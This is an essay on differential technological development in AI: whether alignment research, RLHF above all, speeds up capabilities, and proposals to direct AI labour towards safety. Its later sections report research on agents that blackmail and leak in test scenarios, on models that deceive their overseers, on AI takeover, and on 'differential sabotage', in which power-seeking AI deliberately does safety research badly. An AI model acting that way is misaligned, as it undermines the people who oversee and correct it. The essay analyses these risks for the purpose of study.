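# Differential technological development in AI strategy: accelerating alignment relative to capabilities

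## What it means to speed up alignment relative to capabilities

Differential technological development is the principle that people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, with nanotechnology and biological weapons among his main examples. In AI strategy, it now has the narrower meaning that alignment research (making AI systems act as intended and checking that they do) should advance faster than capabilities research (making AI systems able to do more). Governments now state a version of this aim. Singapore, for example, convened the meeting behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which its AI safety institute published, to draw investment into safety research so that it keeps pace with capabilities. But keeping pace with capabilities,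 advancing faster than them and being ready in time are different goals, and a project can meet one while failing another.

### Bostrom's principle and its ambiguities

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential will probably be built even if it is banned, because the world contains many independent powers and limited means of watching them. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but with self-replicating nanobots a single violation could be fatal. Since people have some influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order, Bostrom proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Examples include deploying defences against nanotechnology before offensive capabilities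 reach many independent powers, and promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to accelerate. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once built it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which dangerous nanotechnology exists without a defence. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now classify it that way. He adds that the argument fails if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders.

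Nielsen gives other examples of technologies that are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but it may make its owner readier to strike first. A vaccine is protective unless one side withholds it from the other. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, but they might also help companies and governments control people, and Nielsen has heard well-informed people call them "obviously" defensive and "obviously" offensive. He advises having independent people repeatedly re-evaluate whether a line of work still reduces risk. He counts successful alignment work as an instance of the principle, but cautions that aligning one developer's system does nothing to align the systems that others build.

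### Why AI is an awkward case

In theory, alignment research and capabilities research are clearly distinct. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as how well a system follows its operators' goals without unintended consequences. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "general capabilities" to mean things such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and sequential decision-making. A similar distinction mostly holds in ordinary software, where few people would confuse making a program faster with making it more secure.

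In AI, one change often improves both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that truthfulness, which sounds like a safety goal, includes accuracy as well as honesty and calibration (confidence that matches how often the system is right), and greater accuracy is greater capability. They use the term "capabilities externality" for progress in capabilities that is a side effect of safety work. Conversely, a better model of the world makes an agent more capable and may also reduce the accidents it causes. The same laboratories, and increasingly the same AI systems, work on both alignment and capabilities. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it aims to build a single automated researcher to advance deep learning and alignment together.

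The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of two outputs from a language model they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which outputs people will like. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This lets them train for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful without being rude.

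People also prefer competent answers, so training on preferences across summarisation, question-answering and coding can make the model generally smarter, as Hendrycks and Mazeika warned. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on RLHF, shows how hard it is to separate safety gains from capability gains. Its appendix includes a questionnaire on how the work improves safety more than general capabilities. The researchers answered that they hoped to increase the capabilities of RLHF, and so improve performance on hard-to-specify tasks such as alignment research.

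To measure the overlap between safety and capabilities, Ren and colleagues combined each of 26 chat models' results on a dozen capability benchmarks into one capabilities score, then correlated those scores with results on safety benchmarks. The correlations were 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two common tests of alignment with human preferences. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure the preference tests behaved like two more capability tests. This is evidence against using such tests to track alignment. It is weaker evidence about alignment research itself, because both tests measure how well people or AI judges like a model's answers, and a correlation across finished models cannot isolate the effect of any one technique.

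### Three ways to apply the principle, three ways to measure it

The most direct way to apply the principle to AI is to speed up safety work with more money, people and computing power. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to measure how their methods affect general capabilities as well as safety. Their example is anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike those a model saw in training. Researchers have improved it without substantially raising the models' general accuracy, so at least some safety work has almost no effect on general capabilities.

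Slowing down capabilities is the more contested route. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as people lock their houses even though locks do not stop a determined burglar. A slowdown also helps when it leaves the order of technologies unchanged. The essay *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes that order from how far away the technologies are. More time lets more of the safety work already under way finish before advanced capabilities arrive.

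Another option is to change which capabilities arrive first, or who gets them first, without changing the overall pace. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies this to cybersecurity, proposing that AI developers give defenders priority access to AI, for example by reserving scarce computing capacity for the most critical defenders. The research organisation Forethought has developed a broader strategy based on the order in which capabilities arrive.

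Success is harder to define, because it can be measured in at least three ways. The first is the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress over some period; Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving a ratio of this kind. The second is the gap, on a given date, between the alignment that the most capable systems need and the alignment that researchers can supply. The third is the order of events, meaning whether a particular protection exists before the danger it is meant to address.

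An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. Suppose today's best system has 50 points of capability and needs 50 points of alignment to be safe, but researchers can supply only 30, leaving a gap of 20. Over the next two years, capabilities will gain 20 points and alignment 6. At 75 points of capability, AI will be able to attack power grids, and a separate team will finish a defence in month 27. Project A would add 4 points to alignment and 6 to capabilities over the two years. Project B would add nothing to alignment and 2 points to capabilities, but would finish the grid defence a year earlier.

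| | Alignment gain | Capabilities gain | Ratio | Gap after two years | Grid defence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 6 | 20 | 0.30 | 34 | 3 months before the danger |
| Project A | 10 | 26 | 0.38 | 36 | 4 months after the danger |
| Project B | 6 | 22 | 0.27 | 36 | 12 months before the danger |

Project A speeds up alignment by two thirds and capabilities by less than a third, so its backers could truthfully say it favours alignment. But it also widens the gap between them, because alignment started from a low rate, and it makes the attack arrive before the defence. Project B scores poorly on both the ratio and the gap, but it is better for anyone who depends on the grid.

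Real projects are harder to judge because there is no common unit for comparing progress in alignment with progress in capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest the cautious approach of preferring safety work with almost no capabilities externality. Such work does little to bring dangers forward, however progress is measured.

### Soares's argument from serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, objects even to projects that seem to do well by this measure. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he responds to researchers who defend work that advances capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more. He thinks most such work does more harm than good because it uses up scarce calendar time to make a kind of progress that isn't scarce.

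In his toy model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do in parallel, so 180 researchers would finish them in five years. The other 100 divide into four chunks of 25 years each. Researchers can work on the four chunks in parallel, but within a chunk each step needs the results of the step before, so the whole job takes at least 25 years however many people join.

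Now suppose AGI is 26 years off. If the serial chunks start today, they finish with a year to spare. A project then immediately completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, nine tenths of the total labour, but brings AGI two years closer. The serial chunks still need 25 years, and only 24 remain. The project also contributed little, since 36 researchers working through those 25 years would have completed the parallel work anyway.

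Soares classes studying how existing AI systems behave as parallel work, because thousands of people can make observations at once, and finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation as serial work. In the worst case, only a new generation raised on a half-finished theory can see past its mistakes, which is how Soares reads the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics. He is more tolerant of theoretical work that might advance capabilities because it also advances the serial work.

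The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the longest chunk took ten years, losing two years out of 26 would do no harm. If AGI were ten years away, the 25-year chunks would fail with or without the project. In this model, the two lost years turn success into failure only if AGI would otherwise have come between 25 and 27 years from now. Nobody knows the real figures, so the harm from lost time is better expressed as the probability that those years would have been decisive. That probability may well be high enough to worry about, but it is much lower than the certainty in the example.

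The model also assumes plenty of researchers. With only 30 people on it, the parallel work alone would take 30 years and miss the 26-year deadline. A project that removed a third of that work but left one year less to finish would then let the whole effort finish on time, because the parallel work would take 20 years and the serial chunks would just fit into the remaining 25.

Another assumption is that the serial work can start now. One commenter on Soares's post gave a counterexample from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. People can mostly make sense of the features that large networks learn from photographs, but not of those that small networks learn from images of handwritten digits. Some research therefore can't start until there is a model worth studying. Suppose such research takes ten years, the model arrives in year 8 and AGI arrives in year 17 (these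 figures are also invented). The researchers have nine years, one too few. A project that brought the model forward by three years and AGI by one would give them eleven. If it brought both forward by the same amount, they would gain no time. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, holds that most useful safety work comes late, which would weaken Soares's case in the same way.

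AI systems might also shorten the serial work itself. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why adding more AI researchers would not be enough. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making any single run much shorter. Trammell adds that how far AI research can run in parallel has "barely been studied". Making AI researchers think faster is different from adding more of them. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. They still expected the computing power needed for experiments to hold progress back. But the serial work Soares has in mind is largely conceptual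 and may need few experiments. At 30 times human speed, 25 years of pure thought would take ten months. However, a system able to do that thinking might already be the AGI that the research was supposed to make safe.

Soares's argument also assumes that the project brings AGI closer. Another commenter asked whether building AGI has its own serial and parallel parts. If it does, and the serial steps are the bottleneck, safety researchers who contribute only to the parallel part may not bring AGI any closer, in which case the two years in the example would not have been lost.

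## Whether alignment work speeds up capabilities: RLHF and safety research at frontier labs

Much of the argument over whether safety researchers bring AGI closer concerns RLHF, and, unusually, people on both sides have given figures. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published a defence of that work and then debated it with critics.

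### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Christiano thinks training on human judgements, as RLHF does, is the simplest plausible way to align an AI system. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people often can't judge the consequences of what a system does, and a system might behave well until it can do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in how it might fail later. He worked on RLHF to get people working on fixes for these problems.

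Christiano thinks researchers struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has implemented the basic solutions. Few people will listen to a warning that RLHF cannot fix some speculative problem if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. Later proposals also reuse parts of RLHF. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and training depends on learning a reward from a costly overseer. He adds that turning theory into working systems builds expertise that will help with future alignment methods, even ones very different from RLHF.

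He concedes that he expected debate and similar methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on methods that work on small models. He calls this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact.

Critics object that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, which hastens dangerous capabilities. Christiano replies that RLHF added little to companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody would develop the technique. He thinks it unwise in any case to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want, and compares that strategy to opposing improvements to the tax code so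 that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them.

He also expects that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their effect on capabilities altogether, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, whereas another 10% working on capabilities might add 3%. This is a reasonable starting point for an average safety project, but it is less useful for judging RLHF, which critics single out because they think it advanced capabilities far more than the average project.

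Christiano also argues that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, or unused potential that builds up while progress is held back and allows a faster jump later. People would underestimate AI systems for longer, then change course abruptly when they noticed their mistake. If developers also held back spending, they would later scale up faster from a lower base. He puts a low value on extra time before systems are close to being dangerous, because he expects most useful safety work to happen on those systems. He thinks these effects together cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

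The overhang argument is hard to reconcile with his claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. If that claim is right, avoiding RLHF leaves little potential unused. The overhang is large only if RLHF made a large difference, and in that case the overhang offsets part of the harm. The argument also assumes that somebody would eventually use the potential, but as one commenter pointed out, people could collectively decide not to rush ahead even if there were an overhang.

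Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by training away their visible symptoms, so that nobody fixes the causes. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also train with a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results, which produces realistic failures to study. He expects that without RLHF, developers would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes. Some critics consider RLHF more dangerous than plain imitation. Christiano thinks this is probably false for models of equal usefulness, but he is unsure and wants experiments to settle it.

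The objection he takes most seriously is that training on human evaluations is impractical. He agrees that if it is, most of the benefits he claims are not real. He doubts the objection because most of the arguments for it apply only to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. He also considers it an open question whether training will produce systems that deceive their overseers despite simple countermeasures. He says the existing arguments make this plausible but cannot justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

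He does not defend all work on RLHF, because progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment. He wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. His examples include models that "know" things they aren't telling people, and questions whose answers human overseers cannot easily judge.

### How much sooner?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He pointed out that many other things had also affected investment, including GPT-3, good chips and OpenAI's existence, and that crediting each with so large an effect would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

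Habryka then explained his figure. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could vary by about half depending on the year, and that about half of this variation came from how well products did. Product success would therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He said he could probably accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of the total, on that definition.

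Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about the effect of the extra investment. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release brought AGI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment because more of it would go directly towards AGI. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

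| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment caused by ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Probably agrees, on Habryka's broad definition |
| How much closer the ChatGPT release brought AGI | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | At least half | Small; supervised training would have had a very similar effect |
| How much closer Christiano's own work of 2017 to 2020 brought AGI | No estimate | A few days |

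The last row comes from a footnote that Christiano added long after the original post. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI in those years, though not among the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. His two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. They cover his part in OpenAI's early language models as well as RLHF. They don't conflict with his larger estimate for ChatGPT, because many other people built it and OpenAI released it almost two years after he left.

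Habryka's figures imply that RLHF alone brought AGI at least four to eight weeks closer, while Christiano's imply a much smaller effect. Their estimates differ because they disagree on two questions about what would have happened without RLHF.

One question is whether supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, would have done nearly as well as RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models from 2022, one with supervised training and one with RLHF, that suggested real but modest differences. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its free, easy-to-use chat interface and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before but had attracted almost no attention because it kept the assistant for research. Habryka thought RLHF made it much easier to stop a chatbot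 from saying controversial things, a problem that had caused earlier attempts to fail.

In February 2023 Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a sign of what a company gets without RLHF. It behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess. Another participant noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that two earlier models without RLHF did not, though poor training data could explain the repetition.

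The other question is whether someone else would soon have built RLHF anyway. Habryka argued that the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built it between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano was confident that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't count this as independent evidence, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. Neither estimated how many months later RLHF would otherwise have arrived, although that delay limits how much the early work could have helped or harmed.

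Part of the dispute may be unanswerable as posed. If ChatGPT needed both RLHF and a free public release to succeed, removing either one would have prevented its success. Each would then have a counterfactual effect of 100%, so it would make no sense to ask which deserves most of the credit.

### What researchers have measured

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had already provided the best evidence on supervised training. It described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked the models' outputs, and the researchers used the rankings for RLHF.

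The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Among models of the larger size, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to the version with only supervised training 73% of the time. Supervised training had already improved considerably on GPT-3, so Christiano was right that much of the gain did not need RLHF. But a 73% preference is not trivial, and it doesn't measure how often each model produces output that would embarrass a company.

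RLHF also made financial sense. The RLHF run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. They saw this as good news for alignment because companies would want to use alignment techniques, but it also means that alignment work can make AI more profitable.

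InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers call this an "alignment tax", and they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the RLHF stage. Whether InstructGPT shows a capabilities externality depends on what counts as a general capability. It gained little or nothing in general knowledge, but it improved greatly at being helpful and carrying out clear instructions, which Hendrycks and Mazeika count as general capabilities. Following instructions better did not always make it safer. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic.

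*Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, compared many finished models to find which safety scores rise as models become more capable. Scores rose on about half of the safety benchmarks examined. The correlation with capability was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82% for a test of knowledge about ethics. Developers can raise such scores just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

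Other scores got worse as capability rose. The correlation was −67% for avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and −88% for a test that scores models higher for knowing less about biological weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains results like the second by noting that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons.

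The choice of metric can matter as much as the property being measured. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between calibration and accuracy when they measured calibration with the Brier score, but only 20% when they used the root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Comparing versions of a single model largely avoids this problem.

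Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they refuse harmless ones, which did measure something distinct. Using an AI judge to score answers was a better predictor of similar results across benchmarks than testing the same concept. A rise in an overall "safety score" could therefore also come from sources other than safety research.

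The evidence is less settled for agents, which act through tools rather than just answering questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, combined scores on two knowledge tests into a measure of capability. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, this measure correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, with an uncertainty range that still included −0.44. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also describes as preliminary the evidence that more capable agents misbehave more.

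Safety seems to depend on more than capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than would be expected from scaling alone. This is encouraging for differential technological development because it means researchers can improve some safety properties without waiting for stronger models. But to measure how much safety research advanced capabilities, researchers need to train the same model with and without a technique, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, and then find out how companies used the improvement.

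### Why labs do safety research at the frontier

Training the most capable models in order to study their safety affects capabilities more directly than developing a new alignment method does. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) makes the best-known case for doing this. Anthropic expects rapid AI progress with very large effects, and considers safety research urgent. It argues that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers limited to weaker models might therefore focus on the wrong problems and methods.

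Another argument concerns competition. In a statement that the forum commenter kouteiheika quoted in December 2025, Anthropic called its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that position to less careful developers.

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they favour protections that developers can quickly add to current training methods over theoretical guarantees that may come too late. They also assume that capabilities will not jump far ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and find mistaken assumptions before the next. Since people will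 struggle to supervise systems more capable than themselves, Shah and colleagues plan to use AI to help.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for a safety-minded company to push the frontier forward. If capabilities grow without large jumps, a model slightly behind the best should show most of the same problems. But if progress is very fast, which Shah and colleagues also consider plausible, a model even a few months old could be far behind.

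Christiano defends RLHF but finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for scaling up faster unpersuasive. He would rather have safety researchers do what works on existing models and prepare for stronger ones. He says much of the apparent benefit of getting a stronger model early comes from easy discoveries that researchers could make just as well later. He also thinks that where people concerned about safety have sped up AI, it was almost entirely by deliberately scaling up models, above all GPT-3, rather than as a by-product of alignment research. If he is right, the objection that frontier labs fuel a race is much stronger than the objection to RLHF.

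Andy Matuschak, a researcher who published notes on *Core Views*, makes a version of that objection in *Anthropic*. He complains that the company does not discuss the strong incentives its founders, funders and staff will have to accelerate, or how its actions will affect other labs. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, then released models such as Claude 3 Opus that the company itself described as advancing it. Such releases can add to the race even if the company's own models are safe, because competitors respond to them. Habryka had the same worry about ChatGPT. Besides the lost weeks, he feared that large, less careful companies would enter the race, and he expected this to make regulation harder.

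Anthropic's policy has since moved further away from pausing unilaterally. In 2023 the company promised to halt training if its safety measures fell behind, but *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported that it dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" (also reported by Futurism).

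This argument has some force against a pause by one company, since its rivals would keep most of their speed. But every developer that considers itself more careful than the others can use it, and if they all do, nobody slows down. It also doesn't justify releasing a stronger model sooner than competitors would have. It is compatible with a slowdown that binds all the leading developers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined calls for one in 2026. Google DeepMind's researchers likewise want common standards to prevent a "race to the bottom".

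Some evidence suggests that it matters who builds frontier models. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between seven developers accounted for about a third of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half in how well they resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. The samples were small, and the researchers do not claim that the developers' practices caused the differences. Even if those practices did, a careful company's better models would have to be weighed against the time everyone else loses because the company is at the frontier. Nobody has estimated that loss for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, even as roughly as Habryka and Christiano did for ChatGPT.

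## Directing AI labour towards safety: the proposals of Carlsmith and Forethought

Frontier models can do research, so whoever controls them can shift the balance between safety and capabilities by choosing what they work on. Two proposals from March 2025 build on this idea. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, wants to direct as much AI labour (research and other cognitive work that AI systems do) as possible towards keeping AI under control. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought want people to develop a broader set of protective AI tools sooner, including tools for forecasting and negotiation.

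### Carlsmith's model and its two feedback loops

In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes an AI developer's capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built so far, from its safety range, the most capable AI it could build safely. The developer needs to keep the frontier within the range.

In Carlsmith's framework, developing advanced AI safely depends on three "security factors". Safety progress extends the range of capabilities that can be developed safely. Risk evaluation tracks and forecasts how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint means holding back or steering development when safety requires it. Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch for spotting it, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way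 is clear.

A hypothetical example shows how the factors interact. Suppose a developer's frontier is at 10 and rises by 2 points a quarter, while its safety range is at 12 and rises by 1. They meet at 14 after two quarters, and from then on the developer is building systems it can't make safe. It can prevent this by speeding up safety work to 2 points a quarter or by slowing capabilities to 1, since either keeps the gap at 2. It also has to estimate its safety range accurately. If it wrongly puts the range at 14 today, it will expect to have four quarters before the frontier catches up, when it has only two.

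In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI even more capable. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already control to strengthen the three security factors, which gives them safe access to more capable AI. He uses "AI for AI safety" to mean strategies that rely on future AI labour to improve our ability to handle the alignment problem. These strategies aim for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop.

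AI could contribute to each factor. For safety progress, it could carry out alignment research, which Carlsmith considers the most important use, or prove software secure so that a rogue AI can break into fewer systems. For risk evaluation, it could design tests of dangerous behaviour and make forecasts, which people can later check against events. For restraint, it could help rivals negotiate, or help develop ways to monitor what computer chips are doing.

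Giving safety the same boost as capabilities would not be enough in the invented example. If AI labour doubled both rates, the frontier would rise by 4 points a quarter and the safety range by 2, so the two would still meet at 14, but after one quarter instead of two. If capabilities research doubled in speed, safety work would have to quadruple in speed to keep the original gap of 2. This is a reason to favour safety when allocating AI labour, as Carlsmith proposes, rather than just making it available to everyone.

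The capabilities loop has already begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Nobody has published a comparable figure for how much AI speeds up the growth of the safety range.

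### What a single scale leaves out

A single scale doesn't capture how AI can be far better at some things than others. A system in the middle of the scale might be harmless in most respects but dangerously good at hacking. Safety is also a matter of probability, and developers have different frontiers and safety ranges. In the example, a second developer with a frontier of 9 and a safety range of 8 would already be in danger, however careful the first was. Carlsmith acknowledges these simplifications, mostly in footnotes, and says the model extends naturally to several dimensions.

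John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments on *AI for AI Safety* that "safety range" could mean what a company could safely deploy if it did everything right, or what it could safely deploy given how companies really behave. The two may be very different, because he thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field. He also questioned treating the frontier and the range as separate quantities, because he does not think most actions affect only one of them.

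Carlsmith replied that every such model trades subtlety for simplicity. He agreed that the two quantities are not independent, but still found it natural to think that risk rises with capabilities and safety has to keep up. RLHF supports Wentworth's factual claim, since the same technique made models easier to steer and more profitable to build. The model can accommodate this if people record a project's effect on both quantities.

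Wentworth also complained that the essay classifies the objections people currently make rather than the ways future AI might fail. Carlsmith accepted that this was a risk and asked what the essay had missed or got wrong.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith pays special attention to what he calls the "sweet spot", a level of capability at which AI can radically improve the security factors but, given the countermeasures in place, cannot disempower humanity. He suggests that developers might reach it, stay there as long as possible and use that AI to do a great deal of safety work.

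If people can slow AI development for only a limited time, Carlsmith would have them do it in the sweet spot. Suppose they can sustain only one six-month pause. If they pause before the sweet spot, human researchers get six more months with AI that is only modestly useful. If they pause within it, they get six months of work from AI that can transform the field. If they pause after it, they will be working with systems that could take over.

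Carlsmith is not sure that restraint is scarce in this way. An early slowdown might make a later one easier, because governments and companies would have practised coordinating and built the institutions they need. He also says plans to race to the brink and then brake "justifiably invite skepticism", because developers might not brake in time and the race would have created momentum. He therefore concludes only that the sweet spot is worth bearing in mind as a target for restraint.

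The sweet spot may also be too small to use, or may not exist, if AI becomes able to take over before it can help much. Better countermeasures would enlarge it, and AI could help build them. But Carlsmith expects that limiting what AI systems can do will not keep people safe all the way to superintelligence. He calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people depend on its choosing not to. One commenter noticed that nearly all of Carlsmith's examples of how AI already helps with alignment involve limiting or watching AI rather than shaping what it wants. If so, success in the sweet spot would not necessarily prepare people for the spicy zone.

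### Can AI do the safety work?

Carlsmith identifies three core objections to relying on AI labour. First, people may be unable to evaluate safety research well enough to get good work from AI that is capable of it. Second, power-seeking AI systems might deliberately do safety research badly while doing capabilities research well, because successful safety research would thwart them. He calls this differential sabotage, and poor evaluation would make it easier. Third, any AI capable enough to help substantially may also be capable enough to take over, so people would need to solve much of the alignment problem before they could use it.

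Carlsmith also has practical worries. AI may be able to automate capabilities research well before it can automate safety research. There may be too little time between the arrival of useful AI and disaster, or companies may not devote enough resources to safety. The idea of using AI for safety research could also give developers an excuse for dangerous work, or speed up capabilities as a side effect.

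One critic of Carlsmith denies that there is a safety loop comparable to the capabilities loop. The critic sees no reason to expect AI to be as useful for safety as for capabilities, and thinks companies have little incentive to make it so. Each advance would then leave safety further behind, and only a halt would give safety a relative advantage.

A rough calculation on the other side assumes AI systems that outperform top human experts and are aligned well enough to try hard even at work that people can't easily check. If a company has about 3 million researcher-years of such labour per year, running at 50 times human speed, and devotes a fifth of it to safety, two months of that safety work would equal about eight years of work by 10,000 experts. These numbers are guesses, but they show that a minority share of a very large labour force could still be enormous. This is only a partial reply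 to the critic, because it assumes AI that is already well aligned, and much of the disagreement is about how to get there.

Others think people must make radical progress on alignment before AI labour can be either safe or useful. Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith quotes, say that relying on AI to solve alignment is an "ordering error", because people need alignment before they can use the AI. In early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further. They thought humanity should enhance human minds, for instance by copying brains into computers, before attempting technical alignment. That would probably require a long global pause.

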